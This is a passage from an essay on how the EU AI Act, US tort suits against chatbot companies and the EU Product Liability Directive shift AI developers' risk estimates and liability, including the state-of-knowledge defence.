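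The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to things like public safety. Developers make the first assessment themselves, and under the code of practice that most of them have signed, they also define which levels of risk are acceptable. But from August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Whether the Commission's judgment replaces an overoptimistic developer's estimate of risk will depend on how often the Commission disagrees with the developer.

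None of these three laws makes developers buy insurance, so neither Weil's remedy for optimism nor Trout's is in place.

American courts are meanwhile applying ordinary tort law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Many similar suits against OpenAI followed, and Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had also sued the company, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. A judgment would replace the developer's estimate of harm with a court's, but only for harm that had already happened. Because these cases mostly concern injuries to individual users, developers may learn from them how often chatbots hurt vulnerable people, but little about the chance of a catastrophe.

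The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes producers pay for deaths, injuries and some property damage that defects cause, even if the producers weren't careless. A court decides whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The developer's estimate of the risk doesn't affect whether the developer has to pay, but it still determines how much care the developer takes, as under any form of strict liability.

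The directive also deals with part of Ramakrishnan's problem, because courts presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. But a company that never looked for evidence has none to hand over. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, a producer can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer can't use this defence just because it didn't know of a danger that others knew about. But frontier developers produce much of the knowledge about their own models, so if none of them investigates a risk, all of them may be able to use it.
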